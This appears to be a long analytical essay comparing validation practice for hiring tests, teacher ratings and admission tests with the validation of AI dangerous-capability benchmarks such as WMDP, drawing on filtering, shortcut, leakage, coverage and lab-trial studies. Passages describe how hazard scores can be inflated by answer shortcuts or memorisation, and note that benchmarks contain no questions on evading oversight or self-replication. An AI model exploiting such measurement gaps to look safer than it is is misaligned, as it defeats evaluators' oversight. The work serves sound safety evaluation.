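The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which three other federal agencies also adopted, set out the evidence an employer needs. The duty to provide it arises when a test has an adverse impact, which usually means that one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. An employer that hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.6 and would have to justify its procedure. It can do so in any of these ways:

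- A *criterion-related* study shows that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance, generally at the 5% level of statistical significance.
- A *content* study shows that the test is a representative sample of important parts of the job.
- A *construct* study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score. The agencies do not accept a test's name, its reputation, testimonials or the number of other employers who use it in place of evidence. They also look closely at any study that measures job performance with another written test.

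An employer may rely on someone else's criterion-related study, much as Standard 1.4 allows, but job analyses must show that workers in both places do substantially the same major tasks. An employer may also keep using a test that lacks full support if it has substantial evidence of the test's validity and a study in progress to supply the rest. A safety framework could adopt a similar compromise, which is fairly practical.

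The legal basis for these demands is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that aptitude tests are presumptively job-related and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study alone, and argued that such burdens push employers into making decisions by race. Former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The government's personnel office has since removed the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, though agencies must still use job-related procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*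 (2026). The EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes affect who has to prove that a test relates to a job and how thoroughly, but not whether the test predicts anything.

### The argument that one validation can serve many jobs

The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued from 1977 onwards that most local validation studies were unnecessary. Employers had found that the same test seemed to predict performance well at one plant and badly at another. Schmidt and Hunter thought most of this variation was due to chance, whereas many psychologists had concluded that validity depended on the details of each workplace, so every employer needed its own study.

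If the true correlation between test scores and performance is *ρ*, the correlations from repeated studies of *n* employees will vary around it with a standard deviation of roughly

(1 − *ρ*²)/√(*n* − 1).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.25 everywhere and each employer studies 68 people, which was about the usual number at the time. The observed correlations will then have a standard deviation of 0.11, so most will fall between 0.03 and 0.47. One employer will conclude that the test is useless and another that it is excellent, although it works equally well for both. Pooling the studies gives a much better estimate than any single study does. Schmidt and Hunter called this approach validity generalization. They concluded that tests of general mental ability predict performance in nearly all jobs, and somewhat better in complex ones.

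A 1998 summary, cited more than 6,500 times, put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. The raw correlations were about half that size, and two corrections account for most of the difference. The numbers here are illustrative.

Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of how well people work, which lowers the correlation. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this. With a raw correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.35.

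The other correction deals with range restriction. An employer that hires only high scorers never sees how the low scorers would have done, and a correlation calculated from such a narrow group will be too small. If *U* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees, the corrected correlation is

*Ur*/√(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²).

With *U* at 1.5, 0.35 becomes 0.49.

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier researchers had misapplied this second correction. They had taken values of *U* from the minority of studies that were predictive and applied them to all the others. The correction suits a predictive study, in which an employer tests applicants, hires the best scorers and measures their performance later. But most of the pooled studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers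 tested people who already had the job. The employer had usually not hired those people on the basis of the test, so their scores were probably almost as spread out as those of applicants. *U* would then be close to 1 and the correction would have almost no effect.

Without that correction, the estimate for general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31, which means the test accounts for about 10% of the variance in job performance rather than 26%. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, now ranked highest at 0.42. Sackett and colleagues still consider selection procedures useful. Their critics reply that current employees are also a somewhat restricted group and that the new analysis should have allowed for job complexity, so the true figure may be higher than 0.31.

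The lower estimate is still consistent with the central claim of validity generalization, since the correlation remains positive across a wide range of jobs. But pooling studies removes only the errors that differ between them. A mistake in a correction that everyone uses will affect every estimate, and an employer that relied on the pooled result instead of running its own study is unlikely to notice.

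A National Research Council committee had raised a similar objection in 1989. The US Employment Service had begun using validity generalization to extend its General Aptitude Test Battery from about 500 studied jobs to about 12,000 in the whole economy. The committee accepted that results from some jobs could apply to unstudied ones, but it rejected a range correction that treated the entire workforce as the applicant pool for each job. It estimated the battery's average validity at only about 0.3.

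Validity generalization is the best precedent for a developer that wants to reuse a benchmark without a new study each time. Schmidt and Hunter could make the argument because hundreds of employers had recorded both test scores and some measure of job performance. A developer would need similar studies of many models that recorded each model's benchmark score and how much it helped people with the task of concern. The developer would also need a reason to expect the relationship between the two to hold for new models, such as a general factor in AI scores comparable to general mental ability in people.

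### Pupils' scores used to rate teachers

American states designed their annual school tests to measure how much of the curriculum pupils had learned. From about 2010, encouraged by the federal Race to the Top grant programme, many states also began using the scores to rate teachers. Rating them on average scores would have been unfair to teachers of disadvantaged children, so states used value-added models, which try to separate a teacher's contribution from what pupils bring with them.

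A simple version is

*y* = *βp* + *γx* + *μ* + *ε*,

where *y* is a pupil's score this year, *p* is last year's score, *x* stands for characteristics such as family income, *μ* is the effect of the teacher and *ε* is everything else. The analyst first uses data on all pupils to predict each one's score from *p* and *x*. The difference between the actual and predicted score shows whether the pupil did better or worse than similar pupils elsewhere. The average difference across a class is a first estimate of the teacher's effect.

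That average is noisy because a class is small, so analysts usually shrink it towards zero. Suppose that real differences between teachers have a standard deviation of 0.15, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores, and that the unexplained part of a single pupil's score has a standard deviation of 0.6. For a class of 25, the analyst multiplies the average by

0.15²/(0.15² + 0.6²/25) ≈ 0.61.

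A teacher whose class beats its predictions by 0.20 gets an estimated effect of 0.12, which is a multiplier of 0.6. With three such classes, the multiplier rises to 0.82. More data can reduce the noise, but it can't correct for systematic differences between pupils that the model leaves out, such as those that arise when a head teacher gives difficult children to the same teacher every year.

In 2014, the American Statistical Association warned that value-added models of teacher performance typically measure correlation rather than causation, and that an effect credited to a teacher may come from something the model omits. It said that most studies attribute 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores to teachers. The association called for every estimate to include a measure of its precision, and cautioned that a teacher's ranking can change substantially when the analyst uses a different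 model or test.

In 2010, the economist Jesse Rothstein found a sign of bias in a simple value-added model using data from North Carolina. The model gave fifth-grade teachers apparent effects on their pupils' gains in *fourth* grade. Teachers cannot influence what children learned before they met, so schools must have been sorting pupils into classes in ways the model did not capture.

The best evidence on the other side comes from two 2014 papers by Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, which linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. When a highly rated teacher moved to a new school, scores in that teacher's grade rose by almost exactly as much as value-added estimates predicted. We would not expect this if the estimates only reflected which pupils a teacher happened to get. Pupils assigned to teachers with higher value-added were also more likely to attend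 college, and having a teacher one standard deviation better in a single grade raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%.

This is unusually good evidence for extrapolation, because the outcome was earnings rather than another test score. Rothstein later replied that changes in teaching staff coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were, and that allowing for this revealed some bias. The economists disagreed about how to interpret that pattern. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff also acknowledged that their data came from a period when teachers' ratings did not depend on the scores. Once jobs are at stake, teachers have a reason to raise scores in ways that do less for pupils, so the same estimate might be less predictive.

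Houston's school district went further than most by using value-added scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. It bought the scores from SAS, a software company that treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers and their union sued, and in 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled on which of their claims could go to trial. He rejected the argument that the system was too irrational to be constitutional, since the law lets a public employer use a fairly imprecise measure. But he allowed the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Each teacher's score depended on those of others, so correcting one mistake could change many other scores, and the district did not make such corrections promptly. In a settlement later that year, Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they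 could not verify.

The court did not decide whether the scores were accurate. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff had shown that value-added estimates are informative on average, but a teacher facing dismissal needs to know whether their own estimate is right.

### Admission tests as state school tests

The SAT and the ACT are commercial tests that help colleges choose applicants. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, American states must test pupils in mathematics and English at least once during high school, using tests that match the state's academic standards. Several states gave all pupils the SAT or ACT to meet this requirement. The law also lets a state allow its districts to use a nationally recognised test in place of the state's own.

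Using a college admissions test to judge schools requires different evidence than using it to admit students. The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements* explains that for admissions, a college needs to know that scores are related to performance in its courses. A state that judges schools by the results also needs the questions to match its curriculum. Otherwise, a school could teach that curriculum well and get little credit for it.

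States use alignment studies to check whether a test matches their standards. A panel of teachers and subject specialists matches each question to a standard and judges how demanding both are. Under Norman Webb's widely used method, each main area of the standards should have at least six questions, and those questions should cover at least half of the area's specific objectives. At least half of the questions should also be as demanding as the objectives they match.

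A 2018 study for Florida's education department found that both tests would need extra questions to cover the state's standards in English and algebra. It also advised against letting districts choose between them and the state test, because the results would not be comparable enough to judge schools fairly. Achieve, an education group that had helped develop the Common Core standards used in many states, warned more broadly that year that teachers would concentrate on what the admission tests covered and neglect the rest.

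The College Board, which owns the SAT, replied that it had redesigned the test in 2016 around the skills that matter most for college, and that these overlapped heavily with state standards. ACT made a similar argument based on its surveys of what college instructors expect. Defenders also pointed out that pupils would sit one fewer test and had a personal reason to try hard. There is also good evidence that requiring an admission test helps identify pupils who are ready for college. The economist Joshua Hyman found in 2017 that when Michigan required all pupils to take the ACT, the results identified many college-ready, low-income pupils who would not otherwise have taken an admission test, and enrolment at four-year colleges rose slightly.

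Hyman's result is a good reason to give everyone the test, but it does not show that the scores measure how well a school teaches the state's curriculum. A state can test everyone and measure this too if it pays for added questions on the parts of the curriculum the test leaves out. Maine made the SAT its high school test in 2006 and later added mathematics questions to fill gaps in coverage.

### Conditions for a sound new use

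Each of these tests was defensible for some purposes but not others. The most defensible new uses met most of the following conditions, which a safety team could also apply to a benchmark.

1. *Someone has measured the outcome that the decision is about.* Schmidt and Hunter had records of job performance, and Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff had earnings. For a weapons threshold, the nearest equivalent is a trial of how much a model helps people with a safe substitute task. A high correlation between LAB-Bench and another written test would not meet this condition.

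2. *Borrowed evidence comes from a setting that resembles the new one in the ways that matter.* The federal guidelines ask employers to show this through job analysis. A developer would have to compare the tasks, the users and the tools available to the model. It would also have to check that any statistical corrections suit its own data, which is where the validity estimates for ability tests went wrong.

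3. *The questions cover what the conclusion is about.* A test can predict an outcome well and still leave out much of the subject, as the admission tests did. A developer could check a benchmark with something like an alignment study, in which specialists match each question to a list of the skills an attacker would need.

4. *The evidence is precise enough for a decision about one case.* A relationship that holds on average across teachers can still give the wrong answer about a particular teacher. A release decision concerns a single model, often one more capable than any in the earlier studies, so the developer needs to know how far individual models have departed from the predicted relationship.

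5. *The relationship still holds once people act on the scores.* Evidence from a period when nothing depended on a test may overstate what the scores mean afterwards. A developer that turns a research benchmark into a release gate should therefore collect new evidence after it makes the change.

6. *Someone other than the user can check the score.* Houston could not defend dismissals based on numbers that the teachers had no means of recalculating. An outside assessor would similarly need a benchmark's questions, the model's answers and the marking rules, which a developer can share privately if publishing them would be dangerous.

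## Whether a score reflects a specific hazard or general ability

A developer with no trial data on a dangerous capability can still argue from general ability, much as Schmidt and Hunter did for hiring tests. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and whatever makes a model good at chemistry exams probably helps with an attacker's chemistry too. Written out in the way Kane recommends, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

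1. Benchmark scores correlate strongly across models.
2. A single general ability explains most of that correlation.
3. Dangerous capabilities depend on this general ability.
4. An ordinary benchmark can therefore stand in for a test of a dangerous capability.

Using ordinary benchmarks as evidence of dangerous capabilities would be convenient, because they are free and every developer already runs them. Tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive to write and risky to publish.

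### How closely scores rise and fall together

Several teams have independently found large correlations between models' scores on different tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 tasks ranging from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling items from a list correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

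These figures depend heavily on which models are in the sample. The leaderboard's models range from under 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to more than 140 billion. Almost any two tests of competence will correlate in such a mixed group, just as reading and arithmetic scores would in a group of six-year-olds and adults. A release decision usually concerns one of the most capable models, which differ much less. Many entries are also near copies of one another, which is why Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591.

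### What the general factor might be

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations among many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's loading on that factor, a measure of how strongly its scores follow the factor, was above 0.76. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in their sample, and named it "Artificial General Ability".

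In a standard analysis of 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns suspects that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, which explained nearly half of its variation. Kearns then built a model that included size explicitly and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This model had three main factors instead of one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They seem to correspond to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps.

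The evidence that size is responsible is weaker than this suggests. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than size, appears to have broken up the general factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also tried to predict the top fifth of scores on a task left out of the analysis. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from the models' results on the other tasks. Kearns's own model did slightly better, at 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The models therefore have something in common beyond their parameter counts. All three factors also rise with size, which is compatible with an underlying general ability.

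A strong general factor doesn't have to reflect a single ability inside the model. Companies that can afford larger models usually also train them on more text and refine them more carefully. Knowledge of contract law and knowledge of virology will then increase together, even if neither helps with the other. Scores can be predicted equally well whether skills depend on one another or just tend to improve together, but the difference matters a great deal once a developer changes one skill and leaves the others alone.

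### Hazard tests and the general factor

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, contains the most direct evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability. It mainly set out to identify which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, since a company could advertise such improvements as progress on safety.

The team started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's position along it as its "capabilities score", and calculated the rank correlation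 between that score and each safety benchmark.

For WMDP, the correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber security. Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model, so these negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to know more of the hazardous material. They concluded that WMDP was not prone to safetywashing, because a company can't improve its result just by making a more capable model.

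The same numbers are less reassuring for a developer choosing a hazard test. The 12 ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. If a single factor produced all of that correlation, each benchmark would correlate with the factor at about √0.675, or 82%. WMDP's figures of 81% to 88% are about what we would expect from another general benchmark. Ren and colleagues warn of the "jangle fallacy", which is assuming that two constructs differ because they have different names. Someone who reads a WMDP score as a measure of weapons knowledge in particular may be making this mistake.

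Training computation correlated just as strongly as the capabilities score, at −91.1% for biology. This gives some support to the EU's decision to presume systemic risk from computation. It also suggests that a regulator who already knew the size of the training run might have learned little more from an ordinary benchmark. However, these models were small by today's standards, and Llama 3 70B was among the best.

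The results support the premise that hazardous *knowledge* depends on general ability, at least as multiple-choice questions measure it. Eight of the 12 ordinary benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so the shared format may explain part of the correlation. The correlation is also between written tests, so it is not evidence about uplift.

Other parts of the risk follow general ability less closely. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models and found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family but correlated only weakly to moderately with how well models resisted manipulation and how usable their harmful answers were. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between models' general ability and their tendency to use dangerous capabilities when given the chance. These results mean that a general benchmark is a poor guide to whether a deployed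 model will help an attacker. They don't count against the premise about ability, because a model can know how to do something and still refuse.

### A score in three parts

A small factor model makes it easier to see what a high correlation can hide. Suppose that a model's score on a test is

*x* = *λg* + *μs* + *e*,

where *g* is general ability, *s* is skill specific to the hazard and *e* is everything else, including luck and quirks of the questions. The loadings *λ* and *μ* set how strongly the score responds to each kind of skill. If *x*, *g* and *s* all have a variance of 1, and *g*, *s* and *e* are uncorrelated, the variance of the score divides neatly:

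1 = *λ*² + *μ*² + Var(*e*).

With *λ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.2, general ability accounts for 81% of the variance in scores, hazard-specific skill for 4%, and everything else for the remaining 15%.

Now suppose that the danger itself, *d*, depends more on specific skill, with *d* = 0.6*g* + 0.8*s*. The correlation between the test and the danger is then

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70.

Only 0.16 of the 0.70 correlation comes from hazard-specific skill, *s*. The rest arises because general ability, *g*, influences both the score and the danger. A developer might reasonably think the test was good, because the correlation is more than twice the revised estimate for mental ability tests and job performance, but the score will be misleading whenever *s* changes while *g* does not.

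The following examples are in standard deviations from the average model, with *e* set to zero.

| Model | *g* | *s* | Score *x* | Danger *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Same model after its developer removes hazardous knowledge | 2 | −2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Average model with specialist training | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Removing the knowledge makes the capable model much safer but barely changes its score. If scores follow a normal distribution, its test score falls from the 96th percentile to the 92nd, while its danger falls from the 88th percentile to the 34th. The model with specialist training is more worrying because it scores only a little above average but is more dangerous than about 95% of models. Someone could produce such a model by training an unremarkable open model on a large collection of virology papers.

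The 81% and the 4% depend on which models are compared as well as on the test. If hardly any models in the group have had specialist training or had knowledge removed, *s* varies little and accounts for little of the variance in scores, even if many questions depend on it. The share due to general ability can also shrink. Suppose a developer compares only leading models, and the standard deviation of their general ability is 0.3 times that of the full group, while *s* and *e* vary as before. General ability then accounts for 28% of the variance in scores, specific skill for 15% and everything else for 57%. A benchmark that ranks the full group well may therefore be rather poor at distinguishing between the few models whose release is in question.

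### Removing the hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) produced the case in which *s* falls and *g* stays the same. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material about dual-use biology filtered out. Their filter searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. In one version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training, so that harmless ones could stay in.

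On a version of WMDP's biology questions that is harder to game, the model trained on unfiltered text got about 43% right and the model trained with the two-stage filter got about 34%. Guessing would get 25%, so the filter removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered model scored only one point lower on MMLU, 44.7% compared with 45.7%, and slightly higher on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology text better than models with other safeguards.

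A developer relying on MMLU would have seen almost none of the change, but WMDP did detect it. WMDP therefore measures something besides general ability, even though it behaved like an ordinary benchmark in Ren and colleagues' correlations. Their sample was unlikely to reveal this because all kinds of knowledge tended to increase together in those models.

The WMDP result may not show how much danger the filter removed, for two reasons. First, the team drew its list of terms from 24,453 documents that WMDP's makers distribute for unlearning research. The filter therefore targeted the test's subject matter, and knowledge of hazards that WMDP leaves out may have fallen less. Second, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was provided. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a research abstract containing the answer. O'Brien and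 colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model, which would limit the uplift. However, a beginner might still need the model to explain it.

The open-book result is also the best argument for the importance of general ability. A model with enough general ability may work out missing facts or find them by searching, so *s* might matter less as *g* increases. These models were too small to test that idea.

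### Evidence that a test measures something specific

Psychologists check whether a test measures what its name suggests by looking for two patterns. *Convergent* evidence is a correlation with other tests of the same construct. *Discriminant* evidence is a weaker correlation with tests of different constructs. If a cyber-attack benchmark correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another cyber-attack benchmark, there is little reason to interpret its score as a measure of cyber-attack ability in particular.

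Kearns writes the factor model for many tests at once as

**x** = **Lf** + **e**,

where **x** is the list of a model's scores, **f** is the list of its underlying abilities and **L** is a table of loadings. For convergent evidence, two tests of the same ability should both have positive loadings on it. For discriminant evidence, a test of something else should have a clearly smaller one.

This evidence would be hard to obtain with the loadings from the worked example. Two hazard tests that each have *λ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.2 would correlate at 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, if their errors are independent. A hazard test and an ordinary benchmark with the same *λ* and no specific part would correlate at 0.81. With 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, the standard error of a correlation of 0.81 is about 0.07, so a difference of 0.04 would be too small to detect. A developer would learn more by changing *s*,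 as O'Brien and colleagues did, and checking that scores change on the hazard tests but not on the ordinary benchmarks.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should decide which correlations to expect before they write any questions. A nomological network is Cronbach and Meehl's name for such a map of expected relationships. Freiesleben, a philosopher, divides the work into four steps:

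1. Specify which tasks make up the capability and how it relates to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that the questions are representative and that the scores agree with those of other tests of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores, then check whether the correlations between capabilities match the map.
4. Where they do not match, revise the benchmarks or the map.

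The main example is reasoning, which should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. This pattern comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities and broad abilities under one general factor. Kearns objects to importing such theories because AI models, unlike people, risk memorising the test during training and improve predictably with size. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the human categories to leaderboard scores but could not get an acceptable model. Freiesleben accepts that the pattern may differ for AI, but wants to start from the human one because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

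The paper contains no new data, and human psychology has no ready-made category for biological weapons capability. A safety team would have to work out for itself how that capability should relate to other abilities, perhaps from threat models like those behind WMDP. For example, it might predict that scores on a virology troubleshooting test will correlate more strongly with scores on a laboratory planning test than with scores on a legal reasoning test, and that the virology scores will fall when the developer filters virology papers out of the training data.

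When results contradict the map, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI benchmarks have been scrutinized much less than psychological tests. A company awaiting a release decision might be tempted to blame either the benchmark or the map, whichever is more convenient, so it should record its predictions before it sees the results.

### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to general ability or the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models got 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. All three were correct on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been correct on only about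 14%, so different models seem able to guess the answers to many of the same questions from the options alone.

The team removed those 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust set.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Two-stage filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

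Even the filtered models got about half of the shortcut questions right. Someone looking only at the full test would overestimate how much hazardous biology all three models know. The two-stage filter also looks weaker than the other filter on the full test but slightly better on the robust set. Skill at spotting a likely answer probably increases with *g*, so shortcuts make a hazard test more like a test of general ability.

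However, a model can sometimes use real knowledge to answer correctly without seeing the question. One of the 405 questions asks what an enzyme does in the influenza virus, and its three wrong options describe things that don't happen, so a model that knows some virology could choose the only true statement. The 31.8% is therefore better read as the share of questions that are open to shortcuts than as the share that models answered without knowledge. The team's other remedy avoids the problem by showing the model only the question and comparing the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored close to chance in this format.

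Leaked questions raise scores in another way. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. If a model has memorised a share *c* of a test and would otherwise get a proportion *p* right, its expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

A model that would score 60% without memorised answers will score 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the questions. On a test as long as WMDP's biology section, 4 points is about three standard errors, and adding more questions does not remove this inflation if they also leak into the training data.

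Leakage probably doesn't explain the results with the questions hidden, because the best of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024. Leakage is a more general problem for public tests, though. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many leading models have memorised parts of mathematics benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI included data from two of them, GSM8K and MATH, in GPT-4's training.

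Memorisation affects a test of hazardous knowledge somewhat differently from a test of mathematics. A model that has memorised the answer to a mathematics problem may be unable to solve the next one, so its score is weak evidence of mathematical ability. If a model has memorised an answer about a pathogen, it does know that fact, but it may not know a similar proportion of the facts that are not on the test.

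### Counting the questions about dangerous capabilities

Even if scores reflect general ability whatever the questions are about, a regulator may want to know whether the standard benchmarks contain any questions about the capabilities that worry people. Prandi and colleagues counted such questions by comparing 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists as relevant to systemic risk. Five of the benchmarks are common in developers' reports, and the sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions after the team had compared its judgements with those of human experts on 597 questions.

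| Capability in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as images and audio | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

By contrast, the sorting counted more than 100,000 questions as tests of the tendency to state falsehoods, largely because it included ordinary factual questions. The total for handling several kinds of data is also inflated, because most of those questions only describe something visual, such as a geometric figure, in words. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence that the Code requires.

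The zeros result partly from the choice of benchmarks, so the count fairly describes the six general benchmarks but poorly describes the full range of tests developers run. The team left out coding and mathematics tests because it thought they had little direct relevance to safety. But programming is a large part of both AI research and cyber attacks, and four of the five developers whose documents the team reviewed reported results on HumanEval, a coding test. The six benchmarks also exclude WMDP and SecureBio's tests, although the team's own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's.

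The sorting is also least certain for the categories with the fewest questions. Gemini's agreement with the experts on capabilities was good overall, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). But if only 17 of 194,955 questions concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 will probably contain none, so the kappa is almost no evidence of whether Gemini recognises them. The same problem applies to the categories with no questions. Prandi and colleagues reply that gaps this large would remain even with considerable sorting error, and that they were generous in counting questions with only an incidental connection. A careful reader would indeed be unlikely to find many questions about evading oversight in a commonsense quiz. The count of 17 is more doubtful because it depends on whether ordinary virology counts as knowledge relevant to weapons.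 WMDP was designed to collect precursor knowledge, so its criteria would presumably have produced a higher count.

Shares of the total are harder to defend than the counts, because adding 100,000 trivia questions to the collection would cut the share about cyber attacks by a third without removing any information about them. MMLU may already have skewed the shares in a similar way. It contributes 115,700 questions, which appear to include its training questions as well as those used for scoring, since O'Brien and colleagues took 98,764 from the training portion alone.

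The absolute number of questions matters more, because it limits how precisely a score can be estimated. For a model that would get half of such questions right, the standard error is 12 percentage points with 17 questions and 9 points with 31. Both counts would meet Webb's minimum of six questions per area for school tests, but they would probably fail the requirement that the questions cover at least half of an area's objectives, since 17 questions can hardly span chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An area with no questions is the extreme case of construct underrepresentation.

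The argument from general ability can hold even if a benchmark has no questions about a hazard. A test can predict something that none of its questions mention, as the wide use of mental ability tests in hiring suggests. But these benchmarks have no questions about self-replication or AI research, so anyone who cites them as evidence of those capabilities is relying entirely on general ability to predict them.

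Counting also gives every question equal weight. A multiple-choice item about computer networks and a task that takes a model several hours to break into a simulated network would each add one to the cyber total. Prandi and colleagues recommend interactive tests in controlled environments for the missing capabilities. A developer could learn more about a model's autonomy from a few dozen such tasks than from another 100,000 exam questions, but adding them would hardly change the percentages.

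## From biology questions to laboratory work

Researchers have tested Kane's extrapolation link more thoroughly in biology than for any other dangerous capability. A developer who cites LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence about novices assumes that novices can get answers from the model as good as those the testers got, and that good answers lead to good laboratory work. Several teams have checked one assumption or the other, with rather different results.

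### A trial in a working laboratory

The early trials tested only written answers and plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

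*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran with novices in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

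For eight weeks, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Staff taught them only the safety rules, so they had to work out for themselves which equipment and materials they needed. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

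The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered that summer, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on LAB-Bench's protocol and cloning questions and on the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial therefore comes close to directly testing what high scores on those tests meant for novices.

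| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

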